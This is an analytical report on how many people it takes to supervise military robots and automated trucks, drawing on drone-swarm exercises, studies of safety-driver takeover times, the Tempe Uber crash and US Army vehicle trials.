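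Both commanders also found it hard to select vehicles one by one. On some days the swarm mixed real vehicles with virtual ones, and the software did not distinguish between them when it assigned tasks. One commander had to pick out only the virtual drones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area, and described feeling "red lined". Moving a ground robot to within two feet of a particular spot was also slow.

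In the last shift, the two commanders divided the town between them. The researchers measured the workload of one, who was never overloaded and said that sharing the job made it easier. The other found it harder because of the talking and because it was sometimes unclear whose orders had caused what happened near the boundary between their areas.

### Why a loaded truck is different

Most of the vehicles in OFFSET were drones, and some were simulated. In the shifts that produced workload data, a commander working alone never had more than ten real ground robots. OFFSET is therefore not evidence that one soldier can supervise 100 supply trucks.

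The commander could also treat vehicles as interchangeable. If one drone failed to photograph a building, another could do it, and the cheapest cost about $750. But a truck carrying a wounded soldier or a particular battery's shells has to arrive itself. If it gets stuck, somebody has to find out why, decide whether to recover or abandon it, and tell the people waiting for it. That work resembles selecting and positioning single vehicles, which the OFFSET commanders found most tiring.

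The swarm's targets carried printed tags that its cameras could read easily, so the commander didn't need to study video. The team had found live video of little use outdoors in earlier exercises, because the pictures were poor and the links unreliable. But an operator needs a picture to judge whether a truck can cross a flooded dip.

An operator-to-vehicle ratio of 1:100 also leaves out many of the people involved. Team members changed the drones' batteries, ran the software that passed on the commander's orders and served as safety spotters. Simulated enemies had disabled so many drones that somebody also had to walk through the launch area with a device that revived the drones.

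### Voice commands

Voice commands, such as those soldiers give to American Rheinmetall's supply vehicle, free the operator's hands and eyes but occupy speech and hearing. The OFFSET commanders already used both heavily to hear alerts and spoken notices of failed tasks and to answer colleagues' questions. Both commanders said that talking to other people added to their workload, and one described the effort of working out a request and then "re-submerging" into the display. A fair test of a voice interface would therefore need to include normal radio traffic. If a language model turned spoken orders into routes, the operator would also have to check the proposed routes, as with RoboLeader.

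### Tired, moving and under threat

The OFFSET commanders were tired. The team worked seven days a week and spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site, often in the cold. In two closely analysed shifts, one commander's fatigue rating rose from 2 to 5 on a seven-point scale. The workload estimates did not rise with it, but the tasks changed during each shift, so this is weak evidence about the effect of fatigue. The same commander said that shifts of more than three hours were physically tiring, mainly because of standing.

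None of these experiments tested an operator in a moving vehicle. Wright and colleagues' volunteers watched a moving street from stationary chairs. The OFFSET headset reduced motion sickness partly because large changes of view happened only when the commander made them. An operator in a truck on a rough track would feel bumps and turns that the headset did not show.

The closest thing to a threat was a demonstration of the swarm for senior visitors. One commander rated the stress at 7 out of 7 shortly before it started. During the 35-minute demonstration, 16 percent of the workload estimates indicated overload, compared with 5 percent afterwards. Stress was not the only cause, because the demonstration also required sending out as many vehicles as possible. Being watched by visitors is also a poor substitute for the threat of drone attack.

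Browne's *Army Researchers Study UAV/UGV Use Habits* describes an experiment in which 30 soldiers spent five days operating simulated combat vehicles against a virtual enemy. In the Army Research Laboratory's simulation of September 2026, soldiers had two weeks of practice, which may help to explain why their workload ratings stayed stable while those of the civilians in Chen and colleagues' study rose. But people can miss more even when their ratings stay steady, as the small rise in workload with eight robots suggests.

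In *Combat UGVs in Recent Operations*, Böhm, Nohel and Zahradníček (2026) list operator workload among the subjects that still need systematic testing under realistic conditions. They also note that many military ground robots are still mainly driven remotely, so their operators have had little chance to supervise several at once.

Tired operators will probably have more trouble switching between vehicles and miss more events, since both switching and noticing events depend on attention and memory. The effect of danger is harder to predict. A frightened operator might stare at the screen and miss a drone overhead, or watch the sky and neglect the trucks. A unit could assign a lookout so the operator can watch the screen, but each operator's position would then need two people.

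## Safety drivers: experiments and accidents

A safety driver watches only one vehicle, sees the road directly and needs no radio link. But the driver may have nothing to do for hours and then have to take over within a few seconds.

### Hours with nothing to do

The longer people watch for a rare event, the worse they get at spotting it, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Long monitoring also causes passive fatigue, which comes from having too little to do. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) distinguishes fatigue from drowsiness. A driver can be mentally worn out without being close to sleep, but either state leaves less capacity to work out what is happening on the road. *When Context Dominates* (2026) lists long automated drives as a cause of fatigue that may make takeovers worse.

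The closest civilian match to a military follower truck is a platoon, in which an automated truck follows one that a person drives. *Driver Situation Awareness and Perceived Sleepiness during Truck Platoon Driving* (Castritius, Schubert and colleagues, 2021) studied ten professional drivers in a two-truck platoon on the motorway between Munich and Nuremberg. Drivers did not report feeling sleepier in the automated truck than when they drove an ordinary one. This is more encouraging than the simulator studies the paper cites, in which people reacted more slowly after long automated drives. But each trip took only about two hours, and traffic and technical faults sometimes interrupted the automation, so the result is weak evidence about drivers' sleepiness in the fifteenth hour of a military convoy.

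### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time is usually measured from a request or a visible hazard to the driver's first steering or braking. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. Drivers were slower, and their times varied more, after reading a newspaper than after monitoring the system. According to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the simulated car was travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) and takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Since nothing was urgent, the longest times probably reflect how long people chose to take more than how quickly they could have responded.

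Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. It was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Comparisons within the studies show what speeds people up or slows them down:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
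|---|---|
| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Any takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

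The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Many studies did not record drowsiness or the length of the automated drive, so Zhang and colleagues left these out, although both matter a great deal on a long convoy.

The average takeover time is a poor basis for setting the warning time, because a minority of drivers take much longer. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers often allow distracted drivers 7 seconds, which may be too short. The studies they compared recommend 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the recommended warning left drivers 6 seconds after they had taken over, more than twice as long as the takeover itself.

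Drivers need this extra time because grabbing the wheel is close to a reflex, and they can do it before they understand the situation. Liang and colleagues therefore measure takeover time up to the first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down. Even that doesn't prove that the driver chose the right action. In the German platoon, drivers of the following truck spent about 42 percent of their viewing time on the display while the trucks were separating, which is when they had to take over. The lead drivers also spent about 40 percent of theirs on the display, so both drivers could be looking down at once, with nobody watching the road.

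### Failures that nobody announces

In most of these experiments, the system prompts the driver to take over. If the automation fails without detecting it, the driver has to notice the failure without a prompt. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that, in cars that drivers must constantly supervise, many interventions on real roads begin without a request.

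DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes an experiment on a German test track in which 49 people rode in a car that they believed was driving itself. A trained driver in the passenger seat was actually controlling it with a hidden joystick. When the car asked them to take over, people had their hands on the wheel after an average of 5.1 seconds, but four did not try to take control.

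Later, the car drifted into the oncoming lane without a warning. Although the drift was slow, nobody took over both safely and in time. Six people took over slightly late, when the car was already partly in the other lane, and 40 took over too late or did not react at all. The participants were allowed to read or answer emails, so a safety driver who follows the rules should do better.

Drivers appear to respond much faster in records of real takeovers. Liang and colleagues calculate an average response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. But this average can't include failures the driver never noticed, because there was no takeover to time.

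### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the last six seconds:

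| Time before impact | Automation | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 seconds | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 seconds | Detects an object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
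| 1.2 seconds | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Hands over control | Starts to steer, at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The software detected the pedestrian early but did not predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, though Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

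Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake violently for false alarms. The company relied on the safety driver to act during that second, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. By the end of the delay, the software's maximum braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact.

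The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, and she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The investigators described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system less carefully when it seems to work. They cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so better software can make a safety driver less reliable.

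Shortly before that 19-minute stretch began, the system had warned her that it was switching off, and she took control three seconds later.

Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not handle commands from both. Volvo, which built the car, later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car's emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

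About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining driver had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In less than a year, their few checks had identified 18 drivers who broke the phone rules.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It estimated that such a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The 2.25-second average for urgent takeovers is near the bottom of that range, so even an attentive driver might have had little time to spare.

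### Seventeen hours in a follower truck

Comparable military records are scarce. Army Times reported that soldiers at Fort Polk could take over when a leader-follower convoy met an obstacle, a disabled vehicle or an ambush, but it gave no count of takeovers or accidents. Even if the trials' 2,000 miles had passed without an accident, a standard statistical rule would show with 95 percent confidence only that accidents happen less often than about once every 670 miles (1,080 kilometres).

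According to the same article, a long convoy can last 17 hours, and one crewed truck typically leads nine followers. Suppose that each follower carries one soldier, as in RAND's "minimally manned" concept, and that the trucks drive 20 metres apart at 60 km/h. The truck in front brakes hard, but the automation behind it fails to react. If the soldier can brake just as hard, the time available to start braking is

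gap / speed = 20 metres / 16.7 metres per second = 1.2 seconds

At 30 km/h the soldier has 2.4 seconds, which is still less than the average takeover time in the experiments. The table lists how far a truck travels during a takeover, which is also how large the gap would need to be in this example.

| Takeover time | At 30 km/h | At 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds (average in Zhang and colleagues) | 23 m | 45 m |
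| 5.1 seconds (average until hands were on the wheel in DEKRA's test) | 43 m | 85 m |
| 25.7 seconds (slowest in Eriksson and Stanton) | 214 m | 428 m |

With gaps of 85 metres, the nine followers would stretch more than 765 metres behind the leader, making the convoy harder to guard. With gaps of 20 metres, the soldier reacts too slowly to make an emergency stop, so the truck needs an automatic emergency brake that works even when the convoy software fails.

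The soldier may also have other work. Army Times noted that soldiers provide security for the robots, so somebody has to watch the roadside, and an attack is most likely to come from a direction away from the driving hazards. Holding a radio handset or a rifle may slow a takeover as much as the devices in the experiments did. At 60 km/h, a vehicle travels another 22 metres if the takeover takes an extra 1.33 seconds.

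Rest conflicts even more directly with being ready to take over. In their article on the Fort Polk trials, Johnson and colleagues expected freed drivers to rest, but a soldier who sleeps in the cab can't also supervise it. In the simulator study *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the seat reclined during the automated drive, and the system told people whether they could sleep. To hand back control, it raised the seat, sounded an alarm and gave them 30 seconds before the vehicle stopped. A follower truck that gave the same notice at 60 km/h would have to drive itself safely for another 500 metres.

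Some failures could affect every truck at once, such as dust blinding all their sensors. If each of the nine soldiers is looking away 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least one of them is looking away 61 percent of the time. In a tight column, one missed takeover can cause a collision.

### What the soldier is good for

Many problems in a convoy do not require a response within three seconds. If a truck stops at a fallen branch, a soldier in the cab can look around, drive past the branch and switch the automation back on. Even a 25-second takeover is far quicker than sending somebody from another truck. RAND's reason for keeping a soldier aboard was to get a stalled truck moving again.

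A soldier can also deal with problems the truck has no sensor for, such as a burning smell or a shifting load. If the automation breaks down completely, the soldier can drive the truck for the rest of the journey.

Protecting the public is harder. A villager might walk into the gap between two trucks as unexpectedly as the pedestrian in Tempe did, and a soldier who is only watching may react too late. It would be safer for soldiers to take over before the convoy reaches a village and drive through it by hand. They would then have a minute or more to put down the radio and study the road.

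### Making the fallback more reliable

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, who records events and watches the road. The NTSB noted that having a companion also reminds the driver of the job. In a follower truck, a second soldier could handle the radio and watch for attack, leaving the driver free to supervise, but this would restore the two-person crew that automation was supposed to reduce.

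Uber also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor. On a convoy, the chime would go off whenever a lone soldier scanned a treeline for that long. The system also can't detect whether a soldier who is facing the road is paying attention to it.

Other measures make it easier to respond. Warnings should use sound or vibration, since people reacted much more slowly to a visual signal alone. Castritius and colleagues suggest testing head-up displays, which show information in the driver's view of the road. Practice also helps, since people in the experiments were faster at their second takeover. Surprise drills might keep soldiers alert, because people in DEKRA's test spent about 44 percent of their time watching the road and the controls after a takeover request, including a false alarm, up from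 35 percent before. But drivers may start to ignore alarms if too many are false.

Uber's new rules limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. A 17-hour convoy without long halts would need five people per truck to follow this rule. Two soldiers who shared the driving equally would each spend eight and a half hours in the seat, more than twice the limit.

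Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph (72 to 40 km/h), which shortens the distance covered during an average takeover from 55 to 30 metres. But a convoy that averaged 45 mph for 17 hours would need almost 31 hours to cover the same route at 25 mph. Its soldiers would be more tired and would spend nearly twice as long on the road, so an army would do better to slow down only in villages and other places where the automation is likely to fail.

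## Army trials with robotic combat vehicles and truck convoys

The US Army has tested robotic combat vehicles (RCVs) and leader-follower truck convoys with soldiers in the field. Published accounts usually give the number of vehicles and sometimes the size of the crews, but rarely how often someone had to intervene.

### Two operators for every robot

The Army wanted robotic combat vehicles (RCVs) to scout for and escort crewed fighting vehicles. *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes three planned sizes. The light model, at up to 10 tons, was meant to be expendable. The heavy model, at 20 to 30 tons, was meant to survive as well as a crewed vehicle.

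Soldiers first tested robotic combat vehicles on a large scale at Fort Carson, Colorado, from early July to early August 2020. The new robots did not exist yet, so engineers had converted four old M113 tracked troop carriers. Roque reports in *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment* that soldiers controlled the four from two vehicles based on the Bradley, a crewed fighting vehicle. Two ordinary Bradleys carried half a dozen scouts, who searched buildings and rough ground on foot, according to Breaking Defense's *Robots & Puddles*.

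Each robot had two operators, one to drive and one to run the gun and sensors. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on new armoured vehicles, said the Army wanted one person to control 12 robots by 2035. That would cut operators per robot by a factor of 24.

The soldiers said they needed about 30 minutes to learn the controls, though Coffman had expected it to take days. The job itself was harder, because besides driving and shooting, the operators had to send reports and arrange casualty evacuations. The Army therefore considered adding an experienced sergeant to oversee each pair of robots and talk to the rest of the unit. Two robots would then take five people, not counting the control vehicle's driver.

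The software could not yet replace either operator. It steered around rocks, stumps and logs, but it could not tell a shallow puddle from one eight feet (2.4 metres) deep, so a person had to look. It could spot targets only while the robot stood still, because the gun and its sights bounced too much when the robot moved. Drivers could not hear the robot or feel it lean. They asked for microphones, and one officer suggested an artificial horizon to show when a robot was about to tip over.

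Earlier in 2020, an Army robot in Europe had done better at an easier task, carrying a load three kilometres to a command post with no human help. It only had to follow a route, while the robots at Fort Carson also had to look for an enemy.

### Twelve robots at Fort Hood

The Army tripled the number of vehicles for its next large experiment, held over about five weeks at Fort Hood, Texas, in the summer of 2022. Aliotta (2022), in *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*, reports that soldiers used six control vehicles and 12 robots, divided among four platoons. Each control vehicle had two robots, as in 2020. If the crews were also the same size, with two operators per robot and one driver per control vehicle, the 12 robots needed 30 soldiers.

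According to Aliotta, the Army concluded from testing at Fort Carson that a two-person crew could "shoot, move, and communicate", but would need technology to reduce the mental strain of longer operations. The Army also wanted a more reliable control link, steadier weapons and sensors, and better autonomous driving.

A technician who looked after the robots' network at Fort Hood said soldiers were talking about sending out a robot in place of a crew and giving the freed soldiers less dangerous work. With the 2020 staffing, replacing a Bradley with a robot would have freed only half a soldier. A Bradley has a crew of three, while each robot needed 2.5 soldiers, because it had two operators and shared the control vehicle's driver with another robot. Adding the proposed sergeant, also shared between two robots, would have cancelled that saving.

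Soldiers from another regiment played the enemy at Fort Hood. A trial against an opposing force is much harder than a drive along a marked course, because the force can hide, move unexpectedly and attack from the side, but it can't reproduce the effect of live fire on the crews or their equipment. The safety observers who followed the robots might also have stopped a robot before a mistake caused an accident.

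By October 2023 the Army had set a nearer-term goal of one operator for two robots. In DefenseScoop's *'The simpler, the better'*, the head of the Army's ground vehicle centre recalls a soldier who rejected an elaborate racing-style steering wheel and asked for a mouse and keyboard. The soldier played a combat video game every day and was sure that setup would allow control of several robots. The Army was right to listen to the soldier about the controls, but the soldier's confidence is weak evidence of how many robots one person can handle, because people in the laboratory missed more without feeling much busier.

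### Close enough to be hit

Early in 2024, soldiers tested RCV prototypes at Fort Irwin, a training area in the Californian desert. A driver and two pairs of operators rode in a control vehicle behind two robots. The radio link worked at 1,000 to 2,000 metres in the open, but trees or buildings could cut that to 500 metres, according to Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions*. The open-ground limit had been 2,000 metres at Fort Carson four years earlier.

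If a robot among buildings meets an enemy tank 1,000 metres ahead, the crew controlling it could be only 1,500 metres from the tank. Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman, who had led the Army's work on RCV requirements, warned that control vehicles within range of cannon or anti-tank missiles were "very vulnerable".

Two Bradleys in the robots' place would have put six crew members at the front. Using the robots required five soldiers, who were between 500 and 2,000 metres further back. But all five sat in one vehicle, so a single hit could kill the whole crew and leave both robots without operators.

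The radio also limited how many robots a unit could use, and adding operators would not have solved this problem. An industry source told Breaking Defense that ten robots could not move to a position and take on several tasks over such a link. Norman said the Army could not reserve a large part of its network for robots because other users needed it.

The Army considered sending some of the signals by satellite. Major General Glenn Dean, who ran ground combat programmes, worried that delays above about 250 ms would make operators oversteer when their own vehicle was travelling at 20 mph (32 km/h). He did not say whether he meant video delay or the full round trip, but a low-orbit satellite link alone usually adds much less than 250 ms.

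Another option was to give the first robots simpler jobs, such as making smoke, firing an explosive line across a minefield, or standing guard two kilometres out with an anti-tank missile. A robot on guard spends most of its time parked, so its operators need little radio capacity and make few steering decisions. These jobs were much less ambitious than the Army's plan for robots that would lead an attack.

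### The third control vehicle

In July 2024, the squadron that had tested the robots at Fort Hood used four of them for reconnaissance and security missions, starting with two control vehicles. *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) reports that the platoon found it needed a third to operate effectively and to use several radio channels. That September, the platoon went to Fort Irwin with three control vehicles for its four robots.

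The Army did not publish the size of the third crew. If it was a full crew of five, the platoon went from 10 soldiers to 15:

| Arrangement for four robots | Soldiers in control vehicles | Soldiers per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Two control vehicles with full crews | 10 | 2.5 |
| Three control vehicles, same eight operators | 11 | 2.75 |
| Three control vehicles with full crews | 15 | 3.75 |

The subheading of Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* gives a ratio of three control vehicles to two robots, which would mean 7.5 soldiers per robot. This seems to be a mistake, because the body of the article and the Army's account both put the number of robots at four.

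The soldiers also had to learn how to talk within the platoon while reporting to their company commander. Fan-out calculations omit this work because they count only the time an operator spends on the vehicles. Better driving software would free some of the operators' time, but the platoon would still have to exchange the same reports.

Short trials like this one can show that a crew is too small more reliably than they can show that it is large enough. The soldiers had trained with the robots and were not under fire. If two control vehicles were too few under these conditions, they would probably be too few in combat. Three might be too few once soldiers had to replace casualties, repair robots and work through weeks of poor sleep. But the platoon was still learning, and practice might have let it manage with fewer people.

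Two retired Army leaders, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, propose giving soldiers more of that practice, according to Military Times. They want brigades to train with large numbers of autonomous systems at their home bases to find failures before a big exercise. They also argue that a brigade can't use many robots if each needs a soldier's continuous control. However, the ratio of control vehicles to robots has been slow to change. The Army Research Laboratory's September 2026 simulation had one control vehicle for two combat robots, as at Fort Carson six years earlier.

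### Cancellation and a turn to kits

The Army stopped developing the RCV in May 2025. It had been about to award Textron a contract after the company's Ripsaw M3 won the competition, according to Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*. Army sources objected to paying almost $3 million for each robot and to depending on one supplier. Nobody quoted in the article gave the number of operators as a reason, so the cancellation does not show that the Army thought the robots needed too many soldiers.

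The driving software had also disappointed. After an assessment in June 2024, an official said industry was "nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". The Congressional Research Service quotes another official as saying the technology needed "a lot of intervention where the soldier has to step in". Without a count of those interventions, nobody outside the programme can calculate the robots' neglect time or how many of them one soldier could have supervised.

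The Army then turned to kits that could automate vehicles it already owned. In August 2025 it paid Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI a total of about $15.5 million to fit their software to light trucks that carry infantry squads. Soldiers were due to evaluate them in May 2026 (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). The Army does not appear to have published the results.

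One of the three companies, Overland AI (2026), did report a separate trial with its own vehicle, the ULTRA. Soldiers used four ULTRAs during a month-long exercise against troops playing the enemy at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The vehicles travelled more than ten kilometres at a time, by day and night, and roughly halved the time needed to distribute supplies. For an eight-kilometre delivery to a sniper team, the soldiers sent a second ULTRA as a decoy.

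This is encouraging, because the soldiers planned missions themselves and an opposing force was looking for them. But it is a company's account of its own product, and it does not give the number of supervisors, interventions or breakdowns. One of its photographs shows an employee training a soldier. The decoy also doubled the number of vehicles that someone had to load, watch and recover for one delivery.

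The Army tested smaller supply robots from six companies in Hawaii in November 2026. An officer there told MeriTalk that moving one wounded soldier can take four others. A robot with two full-time operators would therefore halve that number, but it would not reduce the staff needed for a supply run that an ordinary truck could make with a crew of two. The companies have about 45 days to improve their robots before the Army tries them in missions it designs with the unit.

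Kits might also reduce the crew of the control vehicle. The Army had planned to carry the RCV's operators in the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle, a tracked troop carrier made by BAE Systems. BAE showed a self-driving version in October 2026. If the vehicle could drive itself, its crew could fall from five to four, though one of the four might still have to act as safety driver. In Defense Daily's *BAE Systems Rolls Out New Autonomous AMPV* (2026), a BAE executive said the vehicle was not yet fully autonomous. Its software had to account for differences from driving a car. For example, a heavy tracked vehicle needs power to turn, whereas a car slows down.

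Clearing minefields and other obstacles, one of the simpler jobs suggested for the RCV, has since become a separate programme. Military Times reports that the Army chose four companies in July 2026 to build robots for this work. Operators are to control the robots from beyond the line of sight, which could keep crews further back than at Fort Irwin. The Army plans to assess the robots in early 2027.

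### Nine trucks behind one leader

The Army's main truck trial, Expedient Leader Follower, began in 2017, with up to nine followers behind each crewed truck. Army Times reported in 2021 that the Army had fitted kits to 80 trucks, 60 of them with the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk.

Each month, the soldiers took the trucks on a training mission of three to five days and told the engineers what to change. For example, they asked for grid lines on the remote-driving cameras and got them 90 days later. *New Autonomous Technologies at Camp Grayling Greatly Reduce Risks* (Thomas, 2021) describes how engineers and contractors tested new software in Michigan before soldiers received it. This was a sensible way to develop the trucks, but a transport company at war would have fewer engineers available.

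Aerotech News' *Autonomous vehicles make debut at the National Training Center* (2022) gives the distance that the company's trucks had covered by April 2022:

| Type of driving | Miles | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver aboard | 6,162 | 2.2% |
| Nobody aboard | 2,115 | 0.8% |
| Not specified, presumably ordinary driving | 273,274 | 97.1% |
| Total | 281,551 | 100% |

If these include the unmanned miles that Army Times reported in 2021, the soldiers who rode along were probably in other vehicles in the convoy, not in the automated trucks.

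The 2,115 miles average about 35 miles (57 kilometres) for each of the 60 trucks. The Army may have counted each truck's miles separately, in which case a leader with nine empty followers would have reached the total after 235 miles (378 kilometres) on the road, less than half the distance of a single 17-hour convoy at 30 mph (48 km/h). Driving 235 miles is enough to find common faults, but not to measure how often rare ones occur.

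In April 2022 the company took its trucks to Fort Irwin for an exercise with a full brigade. The trucks covered nearly 200 miles with nobody aboard and about 200 more with passengers who did not drive. The desert roads were a harder test than those at Fort Polk. A sergeant who had trained on the system said learning the basics took about two weeks. The published account does not include the number of times a truck stopped or needed help.

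### When a follower stops

The trucks could follow a leader, drive along points that a soldier had marked on a map, or be controlled by a soldier using a handheld controller like those for video games. An Army officer told Army Times that when a follower could not continue, a soldier took over, drove it around the problem and put it back on the route.

A soldier already in the cab can take over a stopped truck quickly. If the truck is empty, somebody has to walk to it or steer it by remote control. Suppose ten trucks drive 50 metres apart and the last one stops. A soldier from the lead truck has to walk 450 metres, which takes more than five minutes, along a road the enemy may be watching. Remote control avoids the walk, but the soldier has to steer by camera while watching for an attack.

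The number of stops matters more than the length of each one. In this invented convoy, let each stop last ten minutes and hold up all ten trucks:

| Each follower stops once in | Stops during 17 hours of driving | Time standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 153 | 25.5 hours |
| 10 hours | about 15 | 2.6 hours |
| 100 hours | 1 or 2 | 15 minutes |

With one stop per truck every hour, the convoy would stand still for longer than it drove. Putting soldiers in every follower truck, as in RAND's "minimally manned" concept, could shorten the stops but would again expose them on the road. An army therefore needs to know how often the trucks stop before it can decide whether to leave the cabs empty, and the Army did not publish a stopping rate for these trials.

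### Why the trucks lost their kits

The Army closed Expedient Leader Follower in 2023 and paid to convert the trucks back to ordinary ones. It had decided to buy commercial kits instead of putting its own system into production. A spokeswoman told Breaking Defense that the trucks would return to the force for normal use (*Army closing down 'leader-follower' robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions*). Keeping the experimental kits would probably have left the transport company with equipment that was increasingly hard to repair.

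The published explanation concerns how the Army buys technology and includes no finding that the trucks were unsafe or failed to reduce the number of drivers needed. But after six years of work, the Army did not publish a comparison of how many soldiers automated and ordinary convoys needed to move the same cargo.

Soldiers continued to test automated trucks after the closure. During a 2024 exercise in Saudi Arabia, the trucks joined a live convoy with US Marines for the first time and travelled on roads. DVIDS's *Autonomous Vehicles Showcase U.S. Army Innovation at Native Fury 2024* (2024) reports that one crewed truck could lead one to three followers. A participant said that the system "enhances but does not replace" the Army's truck drivers. In his account, it let a unit use a wider range of vehicles without more people or changes to drivers' rest, which is a more modest benefit than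 reducing the size of a transport company.

### The successor programme

The replacement is the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S), a kit for the same type of heavy cargo truck. Higgins (2023) reports in *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System* that the Army paid three companies a total of $14.8 million in December 2023 for four prototypes each. The companies were Carnegie Robotics, Neya Systems and Robotic Research. Robotic Research, now called Forterra, had also made the kits for the earlier trial.

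Neya dropped out at the next stage, and in 2026 the Army chose Carnegie Robotics over Forterra. The winning software comes from a different company than the one that supplied the Fort Polk convoys. Lessons about drivers, spacing and training may carry over, but the old trucks' stopping rate, even if the Army published it, would be a poor guide to how often the new ones will stop.

The U.S. Army's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026), a contract notice from May, lists three required modes: driving in a convoy, remote control by a soldier, and following a planned route. Soldiers had used the same modes at Fort Irwin four years earlier. Since remote control is still required, the Army seems to expect that soldiers will sometimes have to steer the trucks. In June, Army Contracting Command (2026) invited Carnegie Robotics to bid for a ten-year production contract.

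The delivery date has moved in both directions. American fiscal years start in October, so fiscal 2027 runs from October 2026 to September 2027.

| Date of the plan | What the Army aimed to do |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Start fielding trucks in fiscal 2027 |
| Early 2026 | Field the first prototypes in early fiscal 2028 |
| After choosing Carnegie Robotics in 2026 | Give prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal 2027 |

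Defense Daily reported the first plan in *Army Aims To Begin Fielding First Autonomous Logistics Trucks In FY '27* and the second in *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer*. A general had told Breaking Defense in 2025 that a late defence budget could delay the choice of a supplier. The latest date, around spring 2027, is for prototypes, so transport companies may not have working fleets by then. The unit that gets the first trucks could fill the largest gap left by the Fort Polk trials by recording stops, interventions and repair hours from the start.

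### Shuttles on American bases

Driving on a military base is much easier than driving in a convoy, because the roads are familiar and nobody is attacking. The Army has tried to automate base driving before, including with the hospital shuttle at Fort Bragg. In 2020, Fort Carson also planned a year-long pilot with two self-driving electric shuttles to carry soldiers between barracks, shops and the gym (Prater, 2020).

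In November 2026 the Army began new trials at Fort Benning, Georgia, and Fort Hood, Texas. The Pentagon is offering up to $30 million in prizes to companies that could automate some of its more than 150,000 non-combat cars, vans and trucks. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that five teams qualified and that Fort Benning planned to use six vehicles from three of them.

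In the trials at Fort Benning, people first drive the vehicles by hand for a few weeks to map approved routes, which avoid the airfield, ammunition stores and tactical compounds. The vehicles then drive themselves with a safety driver aboard. Officials will allow the driver's seat to be empty only after this stage. Forterra has also announced a month-long pilot there, according to El Cronista.

Mapping every route by hand is practical on a base, where shuttles use the same roads each day. A supply convoy may need a new route every night, with no chance to drive it slowly beforehand. Good results at Fort Benning would therefore be weak evidence of how trucks would perform near a front line, though they could show how many people a fleet needs in easy conditions.

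The Army could save soldiers' time even while the vehicles still have safety drivers, because the companies' own teams, who drove the vehicles to Fort Benning, could fill that role. Forterra plans to let soldiers order rides through an app and to give commanders a live map of every vehicle. Somebody will have to watch that map and deal with stuck vehicles, and these people will count as fleet staff even if none of them is a soldier.

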